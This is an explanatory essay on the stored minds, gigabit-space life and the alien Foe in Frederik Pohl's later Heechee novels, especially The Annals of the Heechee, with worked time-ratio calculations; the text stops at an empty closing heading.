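# Stored minds in Frederik Pohl's later Heechee books

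## What are the later Heechee books, and how does a dead man come to narrate one?

Frederik Pohl (1919–2013) was an American science fiction writer who also worked for decades as an editor and literary agent. The novelist Terry Bisson recounts in an introduction to the German edition of the first three Heechee novels that Pohl was running two pulp magazines in New York at nineteen. Pohl later edited *Galaxy* and *If*. His best-known early book is *The Space Merchants* (1953), a satire he wrote with C. M. Kornbluth. He wrote the Heechee series on and off from 1972 to 2004. It is named after an old alien species that vanished and left working starships behind.

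The later part of the Heechee series consists of three books. *The Annals of the Heechee* (Del Rey, 1987) is a novel narrated by Robinette Broadhead, who died before the story begins. He narrates as a stored mind, a person whose memories and personality run as a program in a machine, usually after the body has died. *The Gateway Trip* (Del Rey, 1990) collects "The Merchants of Venus", the 1972 novella that opened the series, and nine short background pieces that the magazine *Aboriginal Science Fiction* had run earlier in 1990. *The Boy Who Would Live Forever* (Tor, 2004) is a novel that incorporates three stories Pohl had published between 1999 and 2002.

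Broadhead's death, and the machinery that keeps him talking after it, belong to three earlier novels.

### Klara and the black hole

In *Gateway* (1977), people have found an asteroid that the Heechee hollowed out as a hangar. It holds nearly a thousand small starships, many still working, but nobody can read the controls. Prospectors start the drive and go wherever the ship takes them. A few come home rich, but many come back dead or never return. Broadhead, a worker in the food mines, wins a lottery and spends the money on a one-way ticket to the asteroid. According to Wilcox (2019), in *The Heechee Series by Frederik Pohl*, he makes two fruitless trips, then a third on which a black hole catches his ship and its companion. Broadhead escapes but his lover, Gelle-Klara Moynlin, remains trapped, and the scientific bonus for the voyage begins his fortune.

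Much of the novel consists of conversations between the rich, wretched Broadhead and his psychotherapist, a computer program called Sigfrid von Shrink. Broadhead's grief does not end as ordinary grief would, because Klara is alive close to a black hole, where time runs very slowly as measured from far away. While he grows old, she is still living through the first moments after he left her. Years later, his wife can picture a messenger reaching Klara "only a few hours, her time" after he left.

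### Where the Heechee went

The Heechee used the same physics to hide. Their history comes from Albert, Broadhead's information program, which was made to look and talk like Albert Einstein. His speech opens the third novel and is available in English as Baen Books' *Prologue*. He says the Heechee came to the solar system about half a million years ago and worked there for a little over a century. They were looking for life, which is rare. In the whole galaxy they found fifteen species that might learn to write books and build machines within a million years or so, three living technological societies besides their own, and the relics of two more that had died out.

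The Heechee then left in less than a month, taking nearly everything, including the rubbish, from every outpost in the galaxy. They deliberately left a hoard of starships in each system where they expected intelligence to appear. Albert says of these hoards, "One might even call them bait."

Pohl's *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984) explains why the Heechee withdrew. They had learned of another species, the Foe, which was further ahead of them than they were of humanity. The Foe, whom the Heechee call the Assassins, are beings of pure energy. According to Wilcox, the Heechee believed that the Foe had systematically destroyed every organic intelligence they met and meant to remake the universe to suit themselves. The Heechee inferred much of this from ruins and astronomy, and the plot of the 1987 novel depends on how far they were right. Because of this belief, the whole civilisation moved into the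 Core, a refuge inside a huge black hole at the centre of the galaxy, and sealed themselves in.

Time in the Core is slow, and Albert gives a figure from which a reader can work out how slow. A Heechee officer known as Captain takes a ship out through the boundary of the hole, using a device whose name translates as "disrupter of order in aligned systems". The crossing lasts less than an hour for Captain and nearly two months for everyone outside. Two months is about 60 days:

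60 days × 24 hours = 1,440 hours outside, for at most 1 hour inside.

So the ratio is more than 1,400 to one, allowing for the roundness of both numbers.

Pohl did not keep to this figure. In the same prologue, the Heechee peep out of their black hole every few weeks of their time, or every few millennia of ours, and a week to a thousand years is about 52,000 to one. In the 1980 novel, Captain rides a moving belt for a few minutes while Broadhead goes from age ten to junior high school, which is something like 200,000 to one. The lowest figure could perhaps be explained if a ship on its way out has already left the region where time runs slowest, but it seems likelier that Pohl wanted the effect and did not check the sums against each other.

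At 1,440 to one, half a million years outside is about 350 years inside; at 52,000 to one, it is about ten. At either rate, Captain can have served in the crew that took a sabre-toothed cub from prehistoric Earth and still be on active duty when Broadhead is an old man, as the plot requires. But a Heechee who takes a week to think something over lets centuries pass outside. While the Heechee hid, one of the promising species developed a technology and killed itself with it, and two of the existing civilisations met and destroyed each other. The Heechee come out in the third novel because they find humans flying all over the galaxy in the old ships, making noise that might bring the Foe back.

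### How a brain becomes a program

The Heechee left behind a technique for storing the minds of the dead. Pohl (1980), in *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon*, introduces it through cases where it worked badly. Nine ships carried nearly twenty prospectors to an enormous Heechee artifact beyond the planets and did not bring them back. Several survive there as voices behind a panel, the "Dead Men", and a boy named Wan has grown up with almost no other company. Baen Books' *Aboard the S. Ya*, a chapter of the next novel, calls them "computer-stored analogs of dead space prospectors". Wan dials them by number. Number fifty-seven, a woman called Henrietta, drifts from astrophysics to her husband's affair with someone named Doris. Number fourteen lectures on T. S. Eliot. Tiny Jim tells long stories about sex and admits, when Wan presses him, that he made them up.

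The artifact also houses the Old Ones, living descendants of the australopithecines (small early relatives of humanity) that the Heechee took from Africa. Their god is the Oldest One, who was once flesh and blood like them and now occupies a metal body. He is the first stored mind in the series to rule living people. He would normally last a few thousand years in the machine, but he has stretched that to half a million years by spending nearly all of the time on standby.

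One of the Old Ones explains to a captive girl that nobody can make a record from a living person, because the operators have to open the brain and feed it into the machine. The Oldest One remembers needles, then knives at his skull. Broadhead's wife Essie, the expert programmer who wrote Albert, spends weeks on the artifact taking apart the minds stored there. She says that when she writes a program, she tells the computer what it is and what it has to do, whereas Heechee storage works by "direct chemical readout of brain". This difference matters for the rest of the series. Each of Albert's traits goes back to instructions that somebody wrote or that he has since revised, but a stored mind is copied from a brain, and the person who makes the copy need not understand what it contains.

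In Pohl's account, a stored mind can be poor because the copying is faulty or because the original has too little in it to preserve. The Heechee practised on their captive australopithecines, and the early trials failed because the chemistry of the brain did not match the receptors, information was lost in the transfer, or the coding was wrong. After fixing these faults one by one, they stored an old female whom the narrator calls Squint. The recording was sound but still nearly worthless, because there was "not enough of an identity" in her to preserve, only scraps of fact, with pain and fear.

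The Dead Men were educated adults, but they were copied badly. Their sense of time is poor, their answers are erratic, and large parts of their memories are missing. The Oldest One, who "awoke as his exact self" when he was stored, concludes that humans are defective. Essie has a better explanation. The equipment on the artifact suits the brains of the Old Ones, which differ slightly in chemistry from human brains, so it makes errors when it copies humans.

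One episode bears on how much of a person survives in such a copy. Broadhead wants Henrietta to tell him how to steer Heechee ships, and Sigfrid proposes building a false husband, a program that will woo her over what she takes for a radio link. He reasons that it need not be a close likeness, since a mind so badly stored will overlook a wrong answer. At first the plan works, and Henrietta weeps, forgives, and reveals the secret of the controls. But the men leave the program running in the hope of learning more, and when she begins a lecture on cosmology, it follows politely. She realizes it is a fake because her real husband would not have understood a word. "I don't like being lied to," she tells it, and will say no more. Pohl writes the Dead Men as more than recordings, despite what they have lost. Henrietta is obsessive and easy to hurt, but she can still set a trap and draw the right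 conclusion from it.

The Heechee invented storage for themselves, and it works as intended in their own society. Living Heechee carry their stored dead, the Ancient Ancestors, with them and consult them. When they die, they are stored and consulted in turn. The Oldest One treated the human dead on the artifact very differently. He found them so irritating that he banished their storage units to the artifact's far edge, and he kept them only out of thrift. The difference is partly technical, since ancestors who make sense are easier to honour. It is also partly a matter of custom, since the Heechee have an established place for their dead and humans at this stage of the series do not.

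### Who is speaking

The plan to store Broadhead begins as a way of apologising to Klara. Near the end of the 1980 novel he asks Essie whether she could build something like the Oldest One for a human being. She thinks so, given time and a great deal of money, and expects to do "quite a good bit better" than the Dead Men. She reasons that the Heechee designed the process for their own brains and then converted it for the Old Ones, who must differ from the Heechee far more than humans differ from the Old Ones, so a second conversion should be possible. Once he is dead, she can read his brain into a machine and send the machine to the black hole to tell Klara that what happened was not his fault. She asks only that he promise not to die for another five to eight years, while she does the research.

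In *Heechee Rendezvous* Wan, now grown up and searching black holes for his lost father, pulls Klara out of one by accident, which makes the errand unnecessary. Only a few days have passed for her, but decades have passed outside. Broadhead is by now old and ill, and he feels too guilty to think he deserves the transplants that would keep him alive. He sets off after Wan and Klara, dies during the chase, and becomes a stored mind.

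Kirkus Reviews (1984) had little patience with that novel, but noted that it accounts for Broadhead's knowing everything by having him pass into a "datafan", a "pseudoliving state" in which he can reach any stored data. This neatly explains how he can open a chapter by reporting what an estranged friend is thinking 1,908 light-years from Earth. It does not fully explain how he knows the friend's private feelings, which no archive would hold, though the two men are about to make up and Broadhead may simply have asked him. *The Annals of the Heechee* reveals from the start that its narrator is dead, which the earlier novel keeps as a surprise for the end.

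Pohl has Albert, a computer program, question whether the narrator is still Broadhead. Introducing himself in the Baen Books prologue, Albert would like to call himself Robin's friend. He hesitates, partly because he doubts that a program can claim to be a friend, and partly because it is now arguable whose friend he would be. That depends on "who (or what) Robinette Broadhead now is", which he calls a long, hard problem.

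The earlier novel has evidence both for and against a stored copy being the same person. If a mind is its memories and skills, then the Oldest One is right to say that he woke as himself, and a well-made copy of Broadhead is Broadhead. Squint's case also supports this view, because in it a recording can hold more or less of a person's identity. But when Essie first describes her plan, she adds, almost in passing, that she might make an extra copy to keep at home, and asks only whether Broadhead would mind. One Broadhead would then be explaining himself to Klara at the edge of a black hole while another sat with Essie by the Hudson, each remembering the same life up to the same death. They could not both be the one man who died, unless being the same person means something looser for stored minds than it does for people with bodies.

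## How do stored minds live, and how do they treat people of flesh?

When *The Annals of the Heechee* begins, Broadhead has been dead for about thirty years, and people make working copies of their minds to run errands. *Los anales de los Heechees* (Pohl, 1987), Domingo Santos's Spanish translation, introduces this way of life through a party.

The guests are celebrating the hundredth anniversary of the discovery of Gateway. The old asteroid, renamed Wrinkle Rock, is now a home for aged prospectors. Gravity there is at most about a hundredth of Earth's, so weak hearts work less and people who used to totter can turn somersaults. The place also has the best and busiest facilities anywhere for storing minds. When a resident's body is past repair, technicians store the mind, and the resident wakes with sharp eyes and ears, learns quickly and forgets nothing. Of the 13,842 prospectors who ever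 worked out of Gateway, 3,726 have come to the party, and almost half of those are stored.

The guests treat death as something that recently happened to a person, and as a slightly delicate subject. Broadhead laughs at his friend Janie Yee-xing for dying while trying to land a helicopter in a hurricane. He has to apologise, because nobody likes to hear that their death was stupid. Sheri Loffat, an old lover, died the year before, when she was already a great-grandmother. She looks better than when he last saw her more than half a century ago, and she is wearing the clothes she wore on their first night together. She tells him that dying was not a total loss, but she is plainly not used to talking about it.

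### Gigabit space

Stored minds live and meet in gigabit space, a computer-simulated environment. The name has dated, since a gigabit is only 125 megabytes. A Goodreads reader complains that what Pohl meant as an enormous capacity is "now roughly the power of a cheap smartphone".

When Broadhead goes to a party, the hardware that holds him stays in his ship. Once the ship docks and connects to the asteroid's circuits, he can be anywhere they run. He drinks with Sergei Borbosnoy, a student friend of Essie's, in the bar where prospectors once worked up the courage to sign on for a flight. The real room is now a solarium for the frailest residents, but the stored drinkers call up the old bar, with its waitresses, noisy crowd and a trio playing the hits of a century ago. If Broadhead and Essie want a picnic of fried chicken in front of the Taj Mahal, the machines fetch the files for both the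 chicken and the Taj Mahal. The chicken tastes right and the vodka has its usual effect, but nobody gains weight or wakes with a hangover.

Some of the people in simulated places are scenery too. At a simulated café in Paris, passers-by stare when Essie raises her voice, and Broadhead explains that they are not real, only thoroughly programmed. One small dark woman seems more interested than scenery should be, and when he looks again he finds that she is a stored person who has followed an acquaintance there. Even an experienced resident of gigabit space cannot always tell at a glance which figures are stored people and which are only programmed.

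Stored people can also divide their attention in a way that flesh people cannot. Broadhead flies his ship to the party while doing eighteen or twenty other things. He blames this habit for his muddled opening chapters, in which he makes several false starts and apologises for each. He explains that flesh people are linear, so he has to present his thoughts to them one after another.

Among stored minds, a polite person makes contact discreetly, perhaps by "knocking" at a "door" and waiting for an answer, and does not impose his own surroundings on anyone else. General Julio Cassata, an officer of the Joint Assassin Watch, which guards against the Foe, breaks both rules. He dislikes civilians and stored people about equally, and he appears at Broadhead's side without warning, with a large desk, medals and cigar. Essie calls this *nekulturny*, Russian for uncultured. Anyone treated like this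 can retreat to their own surroundings, but Broadhead compares that to two secretaries each trying to get the other's boss on the line first. The next time Cassata replaces the bar with his office and orders the couple to sit, Essie tells him the office is ugly and substitutes the lounge of their ship.

### How fast do they live?

Pohl gives no fixed ratio between stored time and flesh time, but one early scene allows an estimate. As their ship glides in to dock, Broadhead and Essie make love, laze about afterwards, take a shower together and look over the other ships, all in about a quarter of a second. If that feels to them like an hour, the sum is:

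3,600 seconds ÷ 0.25 seconds = 14,400.

Assuming the couple takes an hour, stored minds live 14,400 times faster than people of flesh. The hour is a guess, and a longer time would raise the figure.

Broadhead avoids travelling by radio because he finds the delays tedious, though he does not say there how long they are. A real signal takes about a quarter of a second to go up to a satellite in geostationary orbit and down again. At 14,400 to one, that would feel like an hour to him, so the ratio roughly fits his complaint.

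Elsewhere he hints at a much higher ratio. He says he has known one old Heechee story for thirty years, or perhaps thirty million, and that Albert has been with him for fifty years, or fifty million. That would make him a million times faster than people of flesh. The table shows what each ratio would mean for episodes whose length Pohl gives in ordinary units.

| Episode | Time for flesh people | At 14,400 to one | At a million to one |
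|---|---|---|---|
| Love, rest, shower, a look at the docks | about 0.25 seconds | 1 hour | 3 days |
| Waiting for Klara to finish a greeting | 1.5 to 1.8 seconds | 6 to 7 hours | 17 to 21 days |
| The flight from Wrinkle Rock to the Watch's satellite | 23 minutes | 230 days | 44 years |
| Time before Cassata's duplicate must report | 5 to 6 hours | 8 to 10 years | 570 to 680 years |

The lower ratio fits the first two episodes better. It also fits Broadhead's remark that he can put up with delays of seconds when he deals with Earth from elsewhere in the solar system. A second would be four hours to him at the lower ratio and more than eleven days at the higher one.

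Neither ratio fits the flight. Broadhead calls those 23 minutes an eternity, but he spends them on a talk with Cassata, a meal that he ignores, a lonely walk and a physics lecture from Albert, who apologises for running over when they are about to dock. Even if all this took twelve hours, the ratio would be only about thirty to one. A stored mind could perhaps slow itself down for a long trip, but then Broadhead would have no reason to complain about its length. It seems likelier that Pohl set the speed to suit each scene, much as he did with time in the Core.

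### Talking to statues

At any of these speeds, a living person barely moves. When Broadhead sees his old colleague Frankie Hereira at the party, Hereira is moistening his lips while watching somebody struggle with a champagne bottle. Another friend, Sam Struthers, is coming out of the men's room with his mouth open to greet someone. Broadhead says waiting for them would drive him mad.

Broadhead's solution comes from his childhood in Wyoming, where he watched chess masters in the parks play twenty games at once. He used to wonder how they kept twenty positions in their heads, and later realised that they didn't. A master walked up to a board, looked at the position, made a move and went on to the next. Broadhead does the same with people. He sets up a duplicate of himself in front of each flesh friend, with enough of his programming to smile and begin a conversation, then turns his attention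 elsewhere until the conversation requires a decision.

He can let a duplicate carry on a whole conversation by itself, and he says it will do so as well as he would. When he is too anxious to leave it alone, he can give it each line just before it speaks.

He chooses the second way for Klara. She has come to the party in the flesh, and he finds her standing motionless among the trees. He remembers an old fantasy of closely examining a sleeping lover without her knowledge, and realizes that he could now do it. Essie's presence holds him back, and she also stops him from appearing right in front of Klara's face. She tells him to behave like a decent human being by showing himself at the edge of the trees and walking over, so that Klara has time to prepare. He protests that this will take an eternity, and she answers that he has one. When the duplicate finally arrives, Klara goes up on tiptoe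 to kiss it, and it has to step back because it has no physical body.

Essie's advice is the closest these chapters come to an ethics for dealing with flesh people. Stored minds can watch the living unseen for what feels like hours and think over every word before they answer, while the living can do neither to them. A considerate stored person therefore accepts delays that they could easily avoid.

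While the duplicate is talking to Klara, Albert tells Broadhead that the handsome man with his hand on her shoulder is her husband. Broadhead gives the duplicate its instructions and leaves. He looks in again just as she is starting to introduce the man, and leaves again. Klara is a living woman whom the stored Broadhead has mourned for most of his life, and there is no sign that she knows she is talking to a copy of him. The roles were reversed in *Beyond the Blue Event Horizon*, where the living built a false husband to talk to a stored woman.

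He insists that he is as fond of his flesh friends as of his stored ones. His behavior partly supports this, since he greets them when he could easily keep to people of his own speed, and Klara, who is flesh, affects him more strongly than anyone else at the party. But he also says he avoids telling flesh people about the huge stores of data open to him, because they would think he felt superior. He adds that he doesn't want them to think so, especially as he is superior, a joke he seems to mean.

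Broadhead's boredom also makes him ignorant. Albert tries several times to tell him who else is at the party, but Broadhead keeps putting him off and learns only late that Klara is there. Essie remarks that he seems to have little interest in the flesh people present. This suggests that his affection is real but intermittent.

### Who counts as a person?

Albert takes over the narration for the third chapter and ranks himself low. He is at most a crude approximation of the real Einstein, who died long before humans could store anyone. He describes himself as a data-retrieval system with some decoration, like a bedside telephone in the shape of a teddy bear. He has never felt guilt, jealousy or fear except by analogy. He can still predict how something will affect Broadhead's behaviour at least as well as Broadhead can, which he says does not require understanding.

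His comparison is with the imaginary number *i*, the square root of minus one. A person can put *i* into an equation and get a correct result without any intuitive grasp of what it is. His example is Euler's identity:

*e*^(*i*π) = −1

Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718, and π is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. These numbers don't obviously combine to give minus one, but the equation works. Albert suggests that Broadhead's feelings can be handled in the same way.

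Albert's own behaviour casts doubt on this account. In the same chapter, he says that he worries when Broadhead worries, and he attributes this to his programming. He sulks when Broadhead cuts him short, and he stays to hear a Heechee traveller's tale because he wants to know what happened. None of this proves that he feels anything, since a program that predicts emotion so well could presumably imitate it. But his word alone doesn't settle the matter either, and the rest of the novel makes it harder to accept. He counts for little at the party, where he stays invisible to everyone except Broadhead because the guests have no wish to meet a retrieval system. When Albert's jokes annoy Broadhead, he threatens to have Essie reprogram him, a threat he would be unlikely to make to Sergei.

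The Essie who shares Broadhead's life is a duplicate of his wife, who is still alive. The living Essie wrote the duplicate and revises it from time to time to keep the likeness exact. Broadhead says he cannot detect any difference, but he never sees the original because he could not bear to. He assumes she takes a lover now and then and thinks this is fair, but he does not want to hear about it.

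The two women cannot stay identical for long at the speeds Pohl describes. At 14,400 to one, the stored Essie lives about 39 years for each day her original lives. If the revisions overwrote those years, she would keep losing her marriage, but if they leave them in place, she has long since become a different person, with far more experience than the woman she copies. When Broadhead, talking to the duplicate, calls the living Essie "real", the duplicate looks at him in silence before she replies.

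The General Cassata at the party is a duplicate, which the living Cassata has sent to do business at gigabit speed. When it returns, he will listen to its report and then destroy it. There is room to store it, but it knows everything he knows, and he fears that somebody might find it and torture the secrets out of it. Broadhead wonders how anyone could torture a copy, which has no body. Cassata needs duplicates almost daily and would soon have hundreds or thousands if he kept them, but each time he destroys one, he feels as if he were murdering a twin.

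The duplicate knows what is coming. Broadhead remembers this during a quarrel and feels sorry for a man he detests. A little later the duplicate says that "he", meaning the living Cassata, will be furious. Broadhead wonders whether the duplicate is going mad, but Essie says he is frightened.

Her explanation is persuasive. A copy that expected to wake as the original would have only a few hours' memories to lose. This copy can't expect that, because its original learns what happened by listening to a report and does not take over its memories. It has also begun a life of its own. It dances with a stored woman called Alicia Lo, and smuggles her aboard Broadhead's ship for the journey back to its death. The figures in the table complicate the pathos, because if the copy really runs 14,400 times faster than flesh, the five or six hours it mentions at the party are eight to ten years to it. Pohl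 still seems to want the reader to feel that it has only a few hours left.

Broadhead's sympathy does not extend to his own duplicates. Before he leaves Wrinkle Rock, he takes a last look at the one he left with Klara. It is trailing behind the others and looks unhappy, and he sees at once why: Klara and her husband have their arms around each other. He hurries back to his ship without asking himself what will happen to the duplicate.

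The law in the novel is no more consistent. Albert says that the property of dead people raises hard legal problems, so Broadhead's fortune is in the name of his living wife, or widow, though he can spend hundreds of millions just by asking. Yet convicts can be kept in prison after they die. One prison holds five or six thousand stored convicts who will never leave. One of them, Major Adrian Winterkoop, killed himself on the last and lethal line of the perimeter defences, but the guards reached his body in time to store him, so he is still serving his sentence. Punishing a stored mind makes sense only if he is the same person who committed the crime, and in that case it is hard to see why he should lose his property. The property rule may have a practical reason, since owners who never die leave nothing to their heirs, but that would not justify the prison.

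### Why Broadhead still grieves

On the first page of *The Annals of the Heechee*, Broadhead says he spends his endless time studying, playing, planning and working, and that in between he grieves. The book's Goodreads blurb emphasizes the parties he attends, describing him as "flitting along the wires from party to party" in a "decadent existence".

Albert finds this absurd and lists what Broadhead has: money that pays for a research institute and a fleet of exploring ships, which give him power and a purpose; immediate correction of any health problem; and an excellent wife. Albert traces Broadhead's jealousy and sexual guilt to biology, because males who guarded their mates could be surer that the children they raised were their own. Broadhead has no body now and never fathered a child. Albert says Broadhead fully understands the argument but cannot feel that it is true.

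Even Broadhead's old guilt has lost its original cause, because Klara went back to the black hole with her new husband, Harbin Eskladar, and brought out alive everyone Broadhead had left there. One of them, Dane Metchnikov, has consulted a lawyer about his share of the bonus that began Broadhead's fortune. Albert has already had Broadhead's legal program contact Metchnikov's and found that a hundred million dollars will satisfy him, which Broadhead can easily spare. Klara is pleased to see Broadhead, and most of what remains is his jealousy of Eskladar for carrying out the rescue that he could not.

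Essie suspects that Klara is not the real trouble. She asks Broadhead to say the first word he thinks of, as he used to do with Sigfrid, and he says "mortality". She points out that he can hardly die when he is already dead, but this does not cheer him up. She then shows him a scene of himself at about ten, coughing on a bench in the filthy air of the Wyoming food mines and reading a guide to medical insurance, because his family could not afford the food and care he needed. His mother later went without surgery so that he could have treatment. Essie says children no longer live like that, partly because of what he and the other prospectors found. He answers that there is still the Foe. He gives in and goes back to the dancing, but he feels as if someone had numbed the pain with novocaine.

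Essie wrote most of Broadhead's programs, and she says she could look for the fault and correct it, which would be quicker. He refuses, and she agrees, because they decided long ago to leave his program as it is, faults included, so they can only talk. This largely explains why a man in his position is still unhappy. Without his guilt, he might be cheerful but no longer the man who lost Klara, and he has already given up nearly everything else that tied him to that man.

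Robinette Broadhead also fears losing himself in knowledge. He could take in almost everything that humans and Heechee have recorded, but he is afraid that the small parcel of data that makes up his own mind would be lost in it. Essie remembers sitting in the Lenin Library as a student, sick at the thought of ten million books she could never finish. She tells him that he could finish them, so he should open his mouth and swallow. He still takes in one volume at a time, and asks Albert when he wants to know more.

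## Why does the Foe spare humanity?

Broadhead has good reason to fear the Foe. Albert says they wiped out at least four civilisations and badly damaged two more. They live just outside the galaxy in a kugelblitz, a black hole formed from energy instead of matter, and they are the energy that gives it mass.

The Foe plan to remake the whole universe. They have somehow added so much mass to it that gravity is slowing its expansion. Eventually it will stop expanding, collapse and begin again. According to a guide to the series from the research-database publisher EBSCO, the Heechee feared that the Foe would then make conditions "more favorable for life based on energy". Scientists in *The Annals of the Heechee* suppose that the Foe came into being soon after the Big Bang and decided to act when matter spoiled their surroundings. Albert finds the project elegant. He thinks Broadhead can't see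 this because he had the misfortune to begin life made of matter.

Pohl ties the plan to a real puzzle, which is that galaxies move as if they contained much more matter than astronomers can see. In the novel, the Foe cause this missing mass. In the Kirkus Reviews plot summary, the universe has already begun to contract, but in the novel the expansion is only slowing and the collapse is far in the future. In 1998, teams led by Saul Perlmutter and Brian Schmidt reported, based on observations of distant supernovae, that the real universe's expansion is speeding up, and most cosmologists no longer expect a collapse.

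### What the Heechee found

The Heechee first suspected that the Foe existed because of ruins. They found factories under the ice of a frozen planet, more than 200 times as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun. The planet's rock was of a kind that forms only close to a star, so something had thrown the planet outwards. Another discovery began with a robot probe, a web a thousand kilometres across that weighed less than a fingernail and sailed on starlight. The Heechee listened for more probes for about a century and traced them to a star that had exploded hundreds of thousands of years earlier. On its fourth planet they found the remains of a dam and a tunnel.

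The explanation came from the Sluggards, living creatures who float in the freezing atmosphere of a distant planet. They have governments and poetry, but they do everything extremely slowly. When a Heechee expedition returns to collect recordings of their speech, one debate has been going on for 61 years. To the Sluggards, the translator says, that is seven hours:

61 years × 8,766 hours a year ÷ 7 hours ≈ 76,000.

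The Heechee live about 76,000 times faster than the Sluggards, a wider gap than the 14,400 to one estimated earlier for stored minds and flesh people. When the Heechee took their ship down among the Sluggards to meet them, its high-pitched noise drove the males mad with pain, and the weakest soon died. Broadhead compares this meeting to his own talks with flesh people, which he says don't generally kill anyone.

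The expedition had taken the Sluggards' poems for legends. An old colleague at home realised that they described a real visit by bodiless creatures, who appeared suddenly and caused great destruction. The claim in the Goodreads blurb that no creature that saw the Foe "had lived to tell the tale" is therefore wrong.

### The children on the Watch Wheel

The Watch Wheel, a station with a mixed human and Heechee crew, guards the kugelblitz from six times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. Watchers take shifts in seats wrapped in metal mesh, which let them sense the emotions of distant creatures. Nobody knows whether the seats can pick up the Foe. The Heechee design could not even detect stored minds until Essie and others altered it. Watchers must also keep their own feelings from leaking out, and the station's children learn in school to empty their minds.

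Sneezy, an eight-year-old Heechee boy, lives there with his parents. His friends are Harold, a human boy who bullies him, and Oniko, a human girl whose grandparents were stranded on a Heechee artifact. Oniko wears a Heechee pod with an Ancient Ancestor inside. One evening a drill lasts more than an hour. Sneezy's father, a watcher, admits that nobody had planned it and that two of his colleagues thought they had sensed something. Later the Joint Assassin Watch sends every child away, in case one of them gives off a strong feeling at the wrong moment.

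This precaution brings the Foe to Earth. Kirkus explains that some of them are hiding in the pods, and they travel with Sneezy, Oniko and Harold to a school on Moorea, near Tahiti. Sneezy and Oniko spend their free time there at the data machines, learning things nobody has asked them to learn, and Harold accuses them of cheating. Publishers Weekly (1987) says that Broadhead traces suspicious transmissions to the island. Meanwhile, the Watch has shut down the main communications circuits. In the prison above the school, the guard machines stop and two old terrorists head for the fence.

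### A battle without casualties

The Watch sends its cruisers against the kugelblitz. Broadhead follows with Essie, Albert, General Cassata's duplicate and Alicia Lo, the stored woman the duplicate met at the party. When they arrive, Albert says everyone has probably half-dreamed of the Foe bursting out in a fleet of huge, invulnerable warships. Then he tells Broadhead to look, because more than a thousand metal ships are coming out of the kugelblitz.

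The Foe's ships pass through the cruisers' missiles unharmed, surround the cruisers and vanish. The cruisers, the Watch Wheel and Broadhead's own ship then vanish in turn and reappear in orbit around the Earth, some fifty thousand light years away. Nobody is dead, and everything still works except the weapons. Beings of pure energy have no obvious use for metal ships, so the Foe may have staged the invasion that people had imagined. Broadhead feels that they have gently picked humanity up and put it back in its playpen.

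Albert says that the Foe will not kill anyone now that they have met the five minds aboard the ship. Then he stops answering. Essie can find nothing wrong with his program except that it doesn't run, and she calls it a corpse. She and Broadhead invite Cassata and Lo to their house to work out what they have in common. They differ in ancestry and in the sports they play, and although all of them are stored, so are millions of others.

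Then Lo happens to explain how she died. She was a prospector, so tall and ungainly that people called her the human Heechee. When her appendix burst, doctors offered to cure her and improve her looks. She wanted to be really beautiful, which they couldn't promise, so she chose storage instead. Albert then appears and tells them that they now know the reason. He is no longer quite the program that Essie wrote, because the Foe, whom he now calls the Others, have become part of him.

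### What Albert reports

Albert explains the Foe's decision in separate conversations with his four companions. Put in order, his account runs as follows:

1. The Foe had never met a mind made of matter and did not suspect that protons and electrons could produce one.
2. They saw that some material creatures might interfere with their plan. Most of these creatures seemed to enjoy destruction, so the Foe encouraged them to destroy one another.
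3. During a routine check, the Foe found stored minds on the Watch Wheel and decided to investigate. They could communicate with these minds because stored minds are already much like themselves.
4. They studied the five on Broadhead's ship. Albert had always been a program, Broadhead had died, and Essie and Cassata were duplicates of living people. Only Lo had deliberately given up a living body.
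5. The Foe took her choice as a sign that she knew storage was better. They concluded that all other humans and Heechee would follow her long before the collapse.
6. By then everyone will be like the Foe, so the new universe will suit everyone. The Foe can leave humanity alone as long as humanity leaves the plan alone.

Albert also tells Cassata that no weapon will destroy the Foe. Beings who mean to rebuild a universe of hundreds of billions of galaxies will not be living in only one of them. Destroying the local kugelblitz would be like swatting one tsetse fly and expecting sleeping sickness to end. The Watch therefore has no further purpose and Cassata no longer has a job, which saves the duplicate's life and lets him stay with Lo.

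### Does one volunteer prove anything?

Lo herself objects to Albert that she chose storage only because her body was ill and ugly, and he cuts in to say that she had realised storage was better. Her illness is weaker evidence against him than she thinks, because the doctors could have cured it. Her dislike of her body is better evidence, since medicine could not give her the one she wanted, and people who are content with their bodies have no such reason to leave them. Many people in the novel, including the old prospectors on Wrinkle Rock, put storage off as long as they can.

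The Foe might still be right in the long run, since everyone dies eventually and can then be stored. But flesh people also have children, so flesh will disappear only if they stop. During the flight, Albert told Broadhead that Essie could write a program that would let her and Broadhead have a child, with traits from both, who would grow up as they watched. A wholly stored humanity could therefore continue itself, though perhaps not everyone would want that.

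Albert now describes stored people as permanently alive, but on the flight he was less encouraging. He warned Broadhead that copying errors would build up, and that he would age and probably deteriorate. As an example of a time by which he would no longer be the same man, Albert gave a figure that seems to mean 10²⁰ milliseconds:

10²⁰ milliseconds = 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3.2 billion years.

The novel gives no date for the collapse. If it is billions of years away, the minds that reach it may have little in common with the people who chose to be stored.

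### Better for whom?

Albert says that the Foe are building a better universe. Essie replies that he must mean better for them, and he answers that it will be better for everyone, because everyone will be like them. His answer depends entirely on the forecast about Lo. Anyone who remained flesh would have no place in the new universe, and even now the Foe spare flesh people because of what they expect them to become. Kirkus calls the Foe "merely indifferent", which fairly describes how they regard flesh, but Albert says that they find stored minds very interesting. Even so, he expects no real conversation with the Foe for millions of years, and he asks why anyone would teach a cat to navigate in space.

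The forecast also covers only humans and Heechee. Albert does not say what will happen to the Sluggards, who are still alive and made of matter. He thinks intelligence could arise in any galaxy, and that the Foe would have made sure it couldn't interfere anywhere. If so, material species elsewhere may still be dying because they have no stored minds for the Foe to notice.

Essie is angry about the civilisations already lost. Albert asks what her grandfather would have done if one of his primitive computers had started doing something that might upset his plans. She admits that he would have smashed it, since he had a temper. This excuse for the Foe has some force, because killing something you reasonably believe to be mindless is different from murder. But the Foe had reason to doubt that their victims were mindless. The victims built machines and sent probes to the stars, and by Albert's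 own account the Foe noticed that they enjoyed destruction and took advantage of it. It is hard to see how the Foe could do that while believing that their victims could not enjoy anything. Albert's account also fits poorly with the Sluggards' poems, in which the bodiless visitors bring the destruction themselves.

Albert's comparison is odd because he is a computer program himself. The Foe studied him along with four people who had begun as biological beings or as copies of them. The Foe recognised him as a mind more readily than his owner did, and he reports no sign that they ranked him below the others.

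### Can Broadhead believe Albert?

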